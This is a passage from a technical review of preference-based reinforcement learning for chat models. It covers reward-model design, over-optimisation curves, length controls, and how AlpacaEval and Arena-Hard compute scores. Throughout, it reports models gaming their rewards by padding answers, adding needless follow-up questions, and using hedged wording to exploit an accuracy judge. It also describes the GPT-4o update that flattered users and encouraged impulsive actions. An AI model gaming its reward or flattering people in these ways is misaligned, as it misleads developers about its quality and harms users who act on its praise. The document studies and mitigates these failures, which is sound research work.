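- **Pointwise scores.** When the reward model scored each answer alone, the scores in a group covered only about a quarter of the available range. GRPO's rescaling would undo a simple compression, so the harm probably came from its side effects. Random errors are larger beside small differences, and so is any fixed deduction, such as the one Reflection made for length.
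- **Preference logits.** These are the raw numbers behind the verdict's probability. They saturated during training and gave nearly the maximum reward for marginal improvements or none, much as Wang, Zhu and colleagues found with verdict probabilities.

Reflection does not report scores for these alternatives, so the size of the difference is unknown. But two teams using different models reached the same conclusion about verdict probabilities, which makes the conclusion more credible.

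The results depended on the starting model as well as the reward. Before reinforcement learning began, successive rounds of fine-tuning on example conversations raised Beam's Elo by about 100 points, increasing its expected win rate against GLM-5.2 from roughly 24% to 37%. Reflection then rewrote the reasoning in its multi-turn examples to be shorter and less formulaic. This didn't change the model's Elo at the start of reinforcement learning, but the model improved much faster under the same reward.

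### Nemotron-Cascade

Beam's account gives few details about how other abilities changed as the reward rose. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on a range of tests after each stage of training. NVIDIA trained two 8-billion-parameter models and one 14-billion-parameter model from Qwen3 base models. One of the smaller models can answer with or without reasoning first, and the other two always reason first.

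NVIDIA trained scalar reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on 82,000 preference pairs. Over half of the pairs came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. For the rest, NVIDIA rewrote a prompt to be slightly off topic and had a strong model answer the new version. It then labeled that answer worse than a weaker model's answer to the original prompt. This should teach a reward model to score relevance above polish.

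The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 92.0% to 95.2% with size, but the differences were larger in training. The researchers used each reward model to train the same 7B chat model, then scored the results on Arena-Hard with and without style control, an adjustment that removes the estimated effect of length and formatting. The chat model trained with the 72B reward model had the best style-controlled score. The one trained with the 7B reward model earned more reward by writing longer answers, and its score dropped substantially under style control.

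Training with the 7B reward model also tended to collapse. The researchers had three remedies:

- **A drift penalty**, with β at 0.001.
- **Averaging by answer.** Averaging the loss over each answer first, instead of over all tokens in the batch, stops long answers from dominating the update.
- **Reward shaping.** They standardised the rewards within each group and applied the tanh function, which squeezes them into the range from −1 to 1. A reward 2.5 standard deviations above average then counts for about 1.3 times as much as one that is 1 above, instead of 2.5 times.

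| Reward model | Remedies | Step of best checkpoint | Arena-Hard | With style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Drift penalty | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| 7B | Drift penalty, averaging by answer | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| 7B | All three | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |
| 72B | All three | 500 | 90.0 | 89.1 |
| 72B | None | 600 | 91.0 | 89.4 |

With the 7B reward model, the remedies kept training stable for longer, but reward shaping raised only the ordinary Arena-Hard score, not the style-controlled one. With the 72B reward model, training was stable without any of them. The evidence is limited because every 7B run in the table had a drift penalty, which leaves the penalty's own effect unclear, and the researchers did not report this test for the 14B and 32B reward models. The 7B and 72B rows are also for different chat models, which explains most of the gap in their scores.

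NVIDIA trained the final models against the 72B reward model, without a drift penalty. The chat model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and training ran for about 800 steps. The prompts came from the reward model's own preference data, because unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable. NVIDIA left out mathematics after an early run that included it lowered the score on a mathematics test by 2%.

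The next stage trained the models to follow precise instructions. The table shows scores on Arena-Hard and on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers meet requirements such as a word limit.

| | 8B, always reasons | 8B, reasoning optional | 14B, always reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Arena-Hard** | | | |
| Before preference training | 71.7 | 70.0 | 76.9 |
| After preference training | 89.9 | 90.1 | 93.1 |
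| After instruction training | 86.3 | 88.0 | 90.2 |
| **IFEval** | | | |
| Before preference training | 66.3 | 70.8 | 69.8 |
| After preference training | 45.5 | 50.1 | 56.2 |
| After instruction training | 83.3 | 90.4 | 81.3 |

Preference training raised Arena-Hard scores by 16 to 20 points and lowered IFEval scores by 14 to 21. (The paper lists the 14B model's changes as +19.2 and −12.4, which do not match the scores it reports for that model.) A developer that looked only at Arena-Hard would have missed that the models had become much worse at doing exactly what users asked.

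The gains extended beyond matters of taste to programming, where scores on the LiveCodeBench test rose by 9 to 11 points even though the preference prompts contained no competitive programming. Wang, Lee and colleagues attribute this to less rambling and repetition, which left the models more room to finish their reasoning.

They blame the fall in the IFEval score on a conflict between the two goals. The preference prompts resembled those in IFEval, but the reward model favoured qualities that people generally like over strict compliance. Rewarding compliance alone lowered the Arena-Hard score in early experiments, because a badly written summary, for example, still earns full marks if it stays under a 300-word limit.

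For the two models that always reason, NVIDIA therefore combined the rewards:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \sigma(\hat{r}_{\text{RM}}) & \text{if the answer meets every constraint} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The second term is the reward model's score, standardised within the group and mapped to a value between 0 and 1. A compliant answer receives a total reward of 1.73 if its score is one standard deviation above the group average, and 1.27 if it is one standard deviation below. An answer that breaks a constraint receives 0, however well written it is. The model with optional reasoning was instruction-trained with reasoning switched off and did not need a combined reward.

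After this stage, all three models scored higher on IFEval than before preference training, and they lost only 2 to 4 points of their Arena-Hard gains. The instruction training used the same kinds of constraints that IFEval tests, so the recovery may be smaller for other kinds of instructions.

For *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang and colleagues did instruction training before preference training. They replaced the scalar reward model with a generative one, restored the drift penalty with β at 0.03, and cut preference training to about 30 steps. This time, preference training barely affected instruction-following. Any of these changes could be responsible, but the shorter run and the restored penalty both gave the chat model less opportunity to drift.

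## How chat models exploit the reward

Training a chat model against a fixed reward model for long enough usually makes the chat model worse. Its reward keeps rising, but more and more of that reward comes from exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 points for every extra paragraph because the longer answer in its training pairs was usually the more complete one. The first two extra paragraphs are also worth 0.3 points each to readers, but each one after that makes the answer 0.2 points worse for them. Two extra paragraphs therefore raise both the reward and the value to readers by 0.6. Five raise the reward by 1.5 with no net gain for readers, so training on this reward favors five paragraphs over two.

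Training tends to seem to work at first because early answers differ in ways that people care about and the reward model judges well. Once the chat model has made the easy improvements, more of the remaining difference in scores comes from the reward model's errors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) traces these errors to noisy labels and to neural networks' tendency to learn shortcuts, such as length or phrasing, that happen to accompany good answers.

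### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings of every checkpoint would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They had it label pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored them.

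They expressed the gain in gold score, *R*, as a function of how far the chat model had moved from its starting point. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the formulas for best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here α reflects the early improvement and β the damage from the reward model's errors. The researchers fitted both constants separately for each method. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the reinforcement learning formula gives:

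| KL divergence | *d* | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 64 | 8 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |

The chat model makes about 80% of its possible gain by a KL divergence of 4, and needs five times that divergence to get the rest. The curve is fairly flat near its peak, so stopping anywhere between 10 and 40 would lose less than a tenth of the peak gain. A developer can therefore stop without finding the exact peak, but needs to notice when the gain starts to decline.

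Larger reward models and more preference data led to higher gold scores. A drift penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance, so it worked much like stopping early. The experiment counted the gold model's verdicts as correct by definition, so it left out the mistakes that real annotators make, which a chat model can also exploit.

Later experiments broadly support the curve. The chat models in the story-writing study also peaked and then declined, and larger reward models generally did better both there and in NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade runs. But in the story-writing study, reasoning judges led to steeper declines regardless of their size. The finding about the drift penalty may not hold generally. Ackermann and colleagues' alternative to the penalty gave better results, which suggests that the direction of drift matters as well as the distance.

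Other researchers have tried to make the reward model harder to exploit. Some average several reward models, or subtract a penalty when those models disagree, but Duan and colleagues point out that training and running several large models takes a lot of compute. They instead use one reward model that represents each answer with a small set of non-negative factors, most of them close to zero, and adds up their contributions. This should make the reward model rely less on many weak cues at once, and they report substantially less over-optimisation. The method seems less likely to remove a strong cue such as length if the annotators favoured longer answers.

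### The curve in recent training runs

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, in Reflection's first attempt at training Beam, the model's Elo in the in-house arena peaked early, then collapsed as Beam exploited its reward model. For the second attempt, Reflection switched to stronger judges and stronger anchor responses, and the Elo levelled off early instead of collapsing. Since the judges and anchors changed together, it is unclear which prevented a second collapse. For the third, Reflection also fixed specific ways Beam had been gaming the reward, and the Elo rose throughout training.

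The arena detected the collapse even though its judge and the reward model both relied on Reflection's human labels. A judge that shares labels with the reward model can therefore still catch some exploitation, presumably where the reward model's errors don't come from those labels.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a less obvious divergence between the reward and an outside score in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with GRPO and their own variant, DPPO. GRPO limits the relative change in a token's probability, so it restricts a rise from 0.01% to 1% but may allow a fall from 99% to 80%. DPPO limits the absolute change, which is much larger in the second case.

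| | Reward, step 150 | Reward, step 450 | AlpacaEval 2 at step 150 (length-controlled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 59.39% |
| GRPO | 36.70 | 45.24 | 77.05% |
| DPPO | 51.32 | 70.27 | 80.90% |

After step 150, the reward kept rising but AlpacaEval scores fell, which Qi and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. They therefore report results from step 150. They do not report how far the scores fell, and using AlpacaEval to choose the checkpoint slightly inflates the AlpacaEval score they report.

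At step 150, DPPO had both a higher reward and a higher AlpacaEval score than GRPO, so a high reward is not in itself a sign of exploitation. By then, the average AlpacaEval answer was 44% shorter than the starting model's with GRPO and 36% shorter with DPPO, so this exploitation did not simply come from longer answers.

### Length growth

Writing longer answers is still the most familiar way chat models exploit the reward. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models, with reasoning switched off, on prompts from Chatbot Arena, using the scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B for the reward. They compared ordinary GRPO with group-relative reward rescaling, a version that reduces the reward for longer answers.

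| | Arena-Hard score | Tokens per answer | AlpacaEval score | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B** | | | | |
| Starting model | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| GRPO with rescaling | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| **Qwen3-8B** | | | | |
| Starting model | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| GRPO with rescaling | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

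Ordinary GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's Arena-Hard score from 77.2 to 90.6 but doubled the length of its answers. With rescaling, the score reached 92.8 and the length barely changed, so the main benefit of rescaling was shorter answers.

GRPO raised the smaller model's Arena-Hard score by 19 points but lowered its AlpacaEval score by 6, probably because AlpacaEval's length correction penalized the model's longer answers. A developer using only Arena-Hard would have seen the large gain and missed the drop.

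Group-relative rescaling divides the reward by an amount that grows with length:

$$\hat{R}_i = \frac{R_i}{1 + \alpha\, \ell_i / \bar{\ell}}$$

Here ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the answer's length, ℓ̄ is the group's average length, and α (unrelated to the α in the curve) sets the strength. Li and colleagues used α = 0.33. Take an invented group of four answers:

| Answer | Tokens | Reward | Reward minus average | Rescaled reward | Rescaled minus average |
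|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,600 | 0.70 | +0.075 | 0.458 | −0.011 |
| B | 800 | 0.75 | +0.125 | 0.593 | +0.124 |
| C | 1,000 | 0.60 | −0.025 | 0.451 | −0.018 |
| D | 600 | 0.45 | −0.175 | 0.376 | −0.094 |

D is the shortest but still comes last, because brevity adds little when the original reward is low. With the average length held at 1,000 tokens, cutting an answer from 1,600 tokens to 800 adds about 0.10 to a reward of 0.75, but only 0.03 to a reward of 0.20. Dividing each answer's length by the group's average also allows longer answers to prompts that need them.

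To choose α, Li and colleagues tried several values early in training and looked for the largest one that passed a test in at least 99.9% of groups. The test required an answer with the group's highest reward and average length to stay above the group average after rescaling. With α at 1, answers became much shorter but improved little.

### Other length controls

Reflection used a simpler control for Beam, subtracting a fixed amount for each token in the final answer, alongside a separate charge for reasoning effort:

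$$\hat{R}_i = R_i - \lambda \ell_i$$

Under GRPO, only reward differences within the group matter, so a prompt that needs a long answer does not put all its answers at a disadvantage. But the penalty for 200 extra tokens is the same in a limerick as in a long report, regardless of how good the answer is.

Li and colleagues argue against such additive penalties because the chat model can raise its reward by writing less, regardless of quality. Every additive penalty they tried quickly shortened the model's responses and made its performance much worse. Beam's Elo nevertheless rose throughout its final run, so a linear penalty can work, presumably if it is small compared with the differences in quality.

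NVIDIA faced a different problem with Nemotron 3 Nano. Most of the growth was in the model's reasoning, which the reward model did not see. The chat model was not impressing the reward model with long answers but spending more computation to write better-scoring ones, and NVIDIA judged that chat prompts rarely needed so much. It therefore adjusted the rewards for reasoning and answers separately:

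$$\hat{R}_i = R_i + 0.5\,\tilde{w}_i^{\text{reasoning}} + 0.5\,\tilde{w}_i^{\text{answer}}, \qquad w_i = 1 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

In each group, *w* is 1 for the shortest text and 0 for the longest. Subtracting the group's average from *w* gives *w̃*. The shortest reasoning and the shortest answer could each earn a further 0.5, but only if the original reward was in roughly the top fifth of the group. NVIDIA reports 30% less verbosity with no loss of accuracy. One weakness of the formula is that the shortest answer gains half a point over the longest whether the two are 480 and 520 tokens long or 200 and 2,000.

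*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports a fault common to NVIDIA's method and group-relative rescaling. Both change the reward before GRPO or a similar algorithm subtracts the group average, so training can discourage an answer it would otherwise have encouraged. Answer A in the example is better than average, but after rescaling, training would make it less likely. Li and colleagues' test for α does not prevent this, because it protects only a top-scoring answer of average length.

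When Weng and colleagues applied rescaling to stored answers, it reversed the direction of training for an average of 11.7% of answers across three kinds of graded reward, compared with 0.3% when they reduced the same rewards to pass or fail. A control that works well in mathematics may therefore be riskier in open conversation, where good answers often have similar scores.

The paper's own method, QGLAS, identifies the answers with above-average quality, ignoring length, and gives a bonus to those that are shorter than that group's average. In the example, A and B are above average in quality and have a mean length of 1,200 tokens, so only B, the shorter of the two, gets a bonus. D is the shortest answer overall but gets no bonus because its quality is not above average. The bonus shrinks when the better answers differ clearly in quality.

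Weng and colleagues tuned all three methods to cut length by about a third compared with training on quality alone. The scores below average one test of precise instructions, IFBench, and two parts of Arena-Hard v2:

| | Qwen3-4B score | Tokens | GLM-4.7-Flash score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.46 | 3,792 | 42.95 | 6,571 |
| Quality reward only | 32.04 | 4,207 | 60.30 | 7,199 |
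| Group-relative rescaling | 29.20 | 2,824 | 55.14 | 4,780 |
| NVIDIA's length control | 29.14 | 2,877 | 54.80 | 4,935 |
| QGLAS | 32.28 | 2,845 | 60.03 | 4,904 |

QGLAS kept nearly all the improvement, while the other two methods kept 68% to 76%. Reversed training signals explain part of the gap. When the researchers cancelled only those signals in group-relative rescaling, that method kept 87% of Qwen3-4B's improvement instead of 76%.

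Rescaling looks worse in these results than in Li and colleagues' own, but the task was harder. Li and colleagues removed length that training had added, which returned Qwen3-8B's responses to their original length. In Weng and colleagues' experiments, responses grew by only about a tenth during training, so cutting a third left them well below their original length. Removing padding probably does less harm than removing text the model was already writing before training.

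GLM-4.7-Flash also became worse at following precise instructions after training on the quality reward alone, which the averages don't show. Its IFBench score fell from 53.0 to 40.1. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade models had declined in a similar way. Length control did not restore the ability with any of the three methods.

### Habits other than length

Part of Beam's training used simulated customers who held back information that Beam had to ask for. Beam then began asking follow-up questions in ordinary conversations where the user had already given enough information.

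Reflection added two graders to the preference reward. The first penalised unnecessary content, including follow-up questions and remarks in which Beam validated its own answer. The second penalised missing content, such as when Beam asked for clarification instead of answering or refused without good reason. Reflection weighted each penalty by how often the grader's flags agreed with human labels, then multiplied the preference reward by a factor from each grader. If an answer had a preference reward of 0.75 and only the first grader penalised it, with a factor of 0.8, the final reward would be 0.6. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says these penalties reduced the unwanted questions, but gives no figures.

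Beam also learnt to exploit a reward for factual accuracy, because the judge inferred confidence from wording. Reflection had used five grades, from confidently correct down to confidently wrong, with hedged answers and admissions of ignorance in between. It switched to three, giving 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. It also instructed the judge to treat hedged answers as declining, so vague wording could no longer earn credit for a guess.

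Some of these habits are predictable before training begins. Reflection derived an equation for how quickly a habit spreads:

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2kg\,\pi(1 - \pi)$$

*L* is the natural logarithm of the odds that an answer shows the habit, and π is the share of answers that show it. The constant *k* comes from one earlier run. The key quantity is *g*, the difference in reward between answers with the habit and those without it, in standard deviations within a group. Training will spread the habit if *g* is positive and suppress it if *g* is negative. If *g* is close to zero, the habit should stay about as common.

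With the same *g*, the log-odds of a habit grow about 25 times as fast when half the answers show it as when 1% do. A rare habit can therefore go unnoticed for much of a run and then spread quickly. Reflection estimated π and *g* from a few dozen groups of answers before training, and used the predictions to adjust the reward to suppress formulaic structure and unnecessary Markdown. The method works only for habits that already appear in the model's answers and that someone has thought to measure.

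### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.7 on the main reward and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.8. The main reward alone favors the candid answer, but averaging the two rewards favors the flattering one by 0.65 to 0.55, even though the main reward model is no worse than before.

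OpenAI's tests gave mixed results. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, automatic evaluations missed the problem, and OpenAI had asked its testers to focus on tone and style but hadn't mentioned flattery. Some testers still felt that the model was slightly "off". But users responded well in A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on live traffic, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

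The A/B tests measured real people's reactions, so a poor imitation of human preferences can't fully explain the failure. People may like an answer that praises their plan, then regret acting on the plan. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Even with a self-built judge that perfectly predicted users' immediate reactions, the company could have approved the same update.

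### Signs to watch during a run

The most useful automatic check is to compare the reward with the win rate from a separate judge on held-out prompts at every saved checkpoint. If the reward climbs over several checkpoints while the win rate falls, the run has probably passed its peak. A single small drop may be chance, and the check misses any mistake that the reward model and the judge share.

Length is even easier to monitor, and developers should record it separately for reasoning and final answers. If it grows rapidly, they should read some answers to see what the extra text adds. Steady length is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because flattery takes only a few words and models can replace useful content with padding.

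Counting repeated openings would have exposed the identical first lines in the story-writing study. Repeated endings are worth counting too, because needless follow-up questions often appear there. Exact matching misses answers that follow the same template in different words, so someone should also read a few dozen answers to different prompts in one sitting.

Fresh human labels can reveal errors that the reward model and the judge share, but a run could peak and collapse between Reflection's fortnightly rounds. A round of 250 prompts would contain only two or three examples of a habit that affects 1% of answers, and annotators could easily overlook them. Annotators who judge isolated answers may also reward flattery, as users did, so some of them should read whole conversations with explicit instructions to look for flattery.

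## How AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard produce a score

Developers who want a score from outside their own training setup often use two public benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. In both, a judge compares the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts with those of a fixed baseline model. The benchmarks differ in their prompts, in the form of the judge's verdict, and in how they correct for length and formatting.

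### AlpacaEval 2

Researchers at Stanford made AlpacaEval to track progress on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. They chose its 805 prompts to represent what people typed into Alpaca's public demo. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues describe how the current version, AlpacaEval 2, works:

1. The model under test answers all 805 prompts.
2. For each prompt, the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, sees that answer next to one from the baseline, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. The order is random.
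3. The judge picks an answer, and AlpacaEval records the probability it gave to the tested model's answer.
4. The average of these probabilities is the raw win rate.

The verdict is a single token, so its probability is easy to read off, as Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) note in *JudgeArena*. Their paper presents software for running several such benchmarks with any judge.

Suppose the judge gives a model's answers to five prompts win probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.45, 0.2 and 0.1. These average 0.47, so the win rate is 47%. Counting only which answer the judge picked would give two wins out of five, or 40%, and the near-tie on the third prompt would count as a loss.

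### The length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval's designers originally didn't adjust scores for length, because the people in their data also tended to prefer longer answers. Once the benchmark had a public leaderboard, developers could gain far more from longer answers than they probably would have with human judges. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, its raw win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%, and it fell to 22.9% when they told it to be concise.

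Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. It starts with a regression that predicts the judge's verdict on prompt *x*. With the baseline fixed, the formula is

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta\ell}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here θ is the model's general strength relative to the baseline. Δℓ is the model's answer length minus the baseline's, *s* is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how much length affects the verdict. The last term allows for the baseline being better at some prompts than others. In it, γ<sub>x</sub> describes the prompt, and ψ is how strongly this model's results depend on it. The tanh function makes extra length count for less and less. Its value is 0.76 for an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and 0.96 for one two standard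 deviations longer.

AlpacaEval estimates γ<sub>x</sub> once, from all the models on the leaderboard, then fits θ, φ and ψ for each model separately. A new entry therefore doesn't change anyone else's score. To get the length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval removes the length term and averages the predictions:

$$\text{LC win rate} = 100 \cdot \text{average over } x \text{ of } \sigma(\theta + \psi\,\gamma_x)$$

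Suppose a long-winded model has θ = −0.5 and φ = 0.8, and its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.8 × 0.76, or 0.61. If we leave out the prompt term, the predicted win rate is σ(−0.5 + 0.61) = σ(0.11), or about 53%. Without the length term, it falls to σ(−0.5), or 38%, which moves the model from slightly ahead of the baseline to well behind it.

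The leaderboard of March 2024 had real cases of the same kind:

| Model | Average length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20 |

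The Snorkel model, a version of Mistral trained with DPO, wrote answers 28% longer than the baseline's. It led Claude 3 Opus by six points before the correction for length and trailed it by ten afterwards. Dubois and colleagues found that open models trained on preferences fell furthest in rank, which fits the suspicion that their developers had exploited the judge's bias towards length.

The correction is incomplete. With it, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate still ranges from 41.9% when told to be concise to 51.6% when told to be detailed, and Claude 2.1's from 18.2% to 30.3%. Some of that gap may be deserved, since a brief answer may leave out something useful. The regression can also overcorrect. If a model's longer answers win because they cover more of the question, φ attributes part of that advantage to length, and the model's score ends up too low.

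A length correction also creates a new way to cheat. When Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, an early version of the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9% because it attributed the losses to the answers' short length. They added a penalty that keeps φ small unless there is strong evidence for a larger value, which lowered the corrected win rate to 12.2%.

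*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) reports standard errors of up to 1.9 points for raw win rates but at most 0.26 for length-controlled ones. The smaller errors measure only how well the regression fits, not how much the score could change with a different set of 805 prompts. A length-controlled lead of one point is therefore weak evidence of a better model.

### How Arena-Hard chose its prompts

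AlpacaEval's prompts are fairly simple, and strong models often answer them about equally well. Arena-Hard's creators wanted prompts that separate good models, so they searched for hard ones among the requests that visitors had typed into Chatbot Arena. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, describe the selection for the first version, v0.1:

1. They started with 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and removed duplicates, conversations of more than one turn, and prompts in languages other than English.
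2. They grouped the rest into about 4,000 topics.
3. GPT-4 Turbo gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application.
4. They dropped prompts with fewer than 6 points and topics averaging fewer than 5, which left over 500 topics.
5. They picked 250 topics at random and took two prompts from each, making 500.

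Arena, which maintains the benchmark, gives a stricter cut-off for topics in its own account, an average of at least 6.

A topic made up of greetings averaged 2.7 points out of 7 and one on American presidents averaged 3.2, so Arena-Hard excluded both. A request for a program that counts the faces in each video frame scored 7. In a sample of 75,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, only 17.9% scored 6 or more. Arena-Hard therefore tests models on a demanding and mostly technical minority of the prompts people write.

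The selection made the benchmark more informative. Li and colleagues ranked the same 20 models with the 500 selected prompts and with two random sets of 500 from the same source. Rankings from the selected prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with human voters' rankings, compared with 0.65 and 0.73 for the random sets.

### From verdicts to an Arena-Hard score

In Arena-Hard v0.1, the baseline is GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, and the judge is GPT-4 Turbo. The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, then compares the tested model's answer with the baseline's. It gives one of five verdicts: a tie, or one of the two answers is slightly or much better. It judges every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time to offset position bias, so a full test of 500 prompts produces 1,000 verdicts.

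Arena-Hard then turns the verdicts into wins. A "much better" verdict earns the preferred model three wins and a "slightly better" verdict earns it one, while a tie gives each model half a win, as Yorke (2026) sets out in *Behind Aggregate Scores*. Here is an invented test with four prompts:

| Prompt | Verdict, candidate's answer first | Verdict, baseline's answer first | Candidate's wins | Baseline's wins |
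|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Candidate much better | Candidate slightly better | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | Candidate slightly better | Tie | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Tie | Baseline slightly better | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | Baseline much better | Baseline much better | 0 | 6 |
| **Total** | | | **6** | **8** |

The candidate's score is 6/(6 + 8), or 42.9%. If every verdict had counted equally, three wins, three losses and two ties would have given it 50%. The difference comes from the fourth prompt, which carries 6 of the 14 units. The weighting lowers the score of a model that is usually slightly better but sometimes fails badly. A developer may want this, but it means the score is not the share of prompts on which the judge preferred the model.

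Arena-Hard computes its scores by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these wins. With a single baseline and no correction for style, the resulting score equals the share calculated above. To estimate the uncertainty, Arena-Hard repeatedly resamples the comparisons at random and recalculates the score. On the v0.1 leaderboard, Claude 3 Opus scored 60.4%, give or take 2.5 points.

### Style control

Arena-Hard borrowed its correction for style from Chatbot Arena, where it first applied to human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced it after users of the site asked why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. (LMSYS was the research organisation that ran Chatbot Arena.) The method adds the difference in style between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula:

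$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\right), \qquad z_k = \text{normalise}\!\left(\frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}\right)$$

The β terms are the models' strengths. The features *f*<sub>k</sub> are an answer's length in tokens and its use of headings, bold text and lists. Each γ<sub>k</sub> is the estimated effect of feature *f*<sub>k</sub> on the verdict. (These γ terms are unrelated to the γ<sub>x</sub> in AlpacaEval's formula.) Dividing the difference between two answers' values by their sum makes it proportional to their size. A gap of 20 tokens therefore gives a difference of 0.02 before normalisation for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

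Length mattered most in the human votes, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are equally strong and one answer is a standard deviation longer by this measure, people pick the longer answer about 56% of the time (σ(0.249)). After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

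Li and colleagues tested the same correction on Arena-Hard by giving Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct different instructions about style:

| Instruction | Average tokens | Raw score | Style-controlled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 606 | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| As much detail as possible | 834 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| As much Markdown as possible | 601 | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| No Markdown | 522 | 37.5 | 39.9 |
| Be chatty | 623 | 44.3 | 39.5 |

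Asking for detail raised the raw score by nine points but did not raise the style-controlled score. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can game the controlled scores through length or Markdown. Their results support this for simple instructions, which also failed to raise the controlled scores of Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo. But they did not train a model against the judge, and such training can uncover subtler habits than these instructions produce. The correction may also be too strong, since heavy Markdown barely affected the raw score but lowered the controlled score by seven points.

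Arena-Hard fits one set of style coefficients to all its models together, while AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient to each. A model's style-controlled Arena-Hard score can therefore shift when the pool of models changes, even if the judge's verdicts on that model stay the same.

A developer does best to look at both the raw and the controlled score. People who like an answer's formatting do prefer the answer, so the raw score would be the better guide to their preferences if judges and people responded to style in the same way. But most of the model judges in the Markdown test in *Judging the Judges* favoured formatting much more than people did, so a raw score can overstate the improvement users would notice. If training raises the raw score and leaves the controlled one flat, as reward shaping did with NVIDIA's 7B reward model, the gain is probably in presentation.

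LMSYS acknowledged that the method relies on observational data rather than experiments. Longer answers may also be better reasoned, in which case the regression attributes some of the effect of better reasoning to style.

### What changed in Arena-Hard v2.0

By 2025 many models beat GPT-4-0314 easily, so Arena-Hard scores bunched together near the top of the scale. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rise from 50% to 64% is a gain of about 100 Elo points, and so is a rise from 91% to 95%. NVIDIA's largest Nemotron-Cascade model had already reached that upper range. Arena-Hard 2.0 introduced stronger baselines, new judges and a creative writing section.

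| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v0.1 | Arena-Hard v2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
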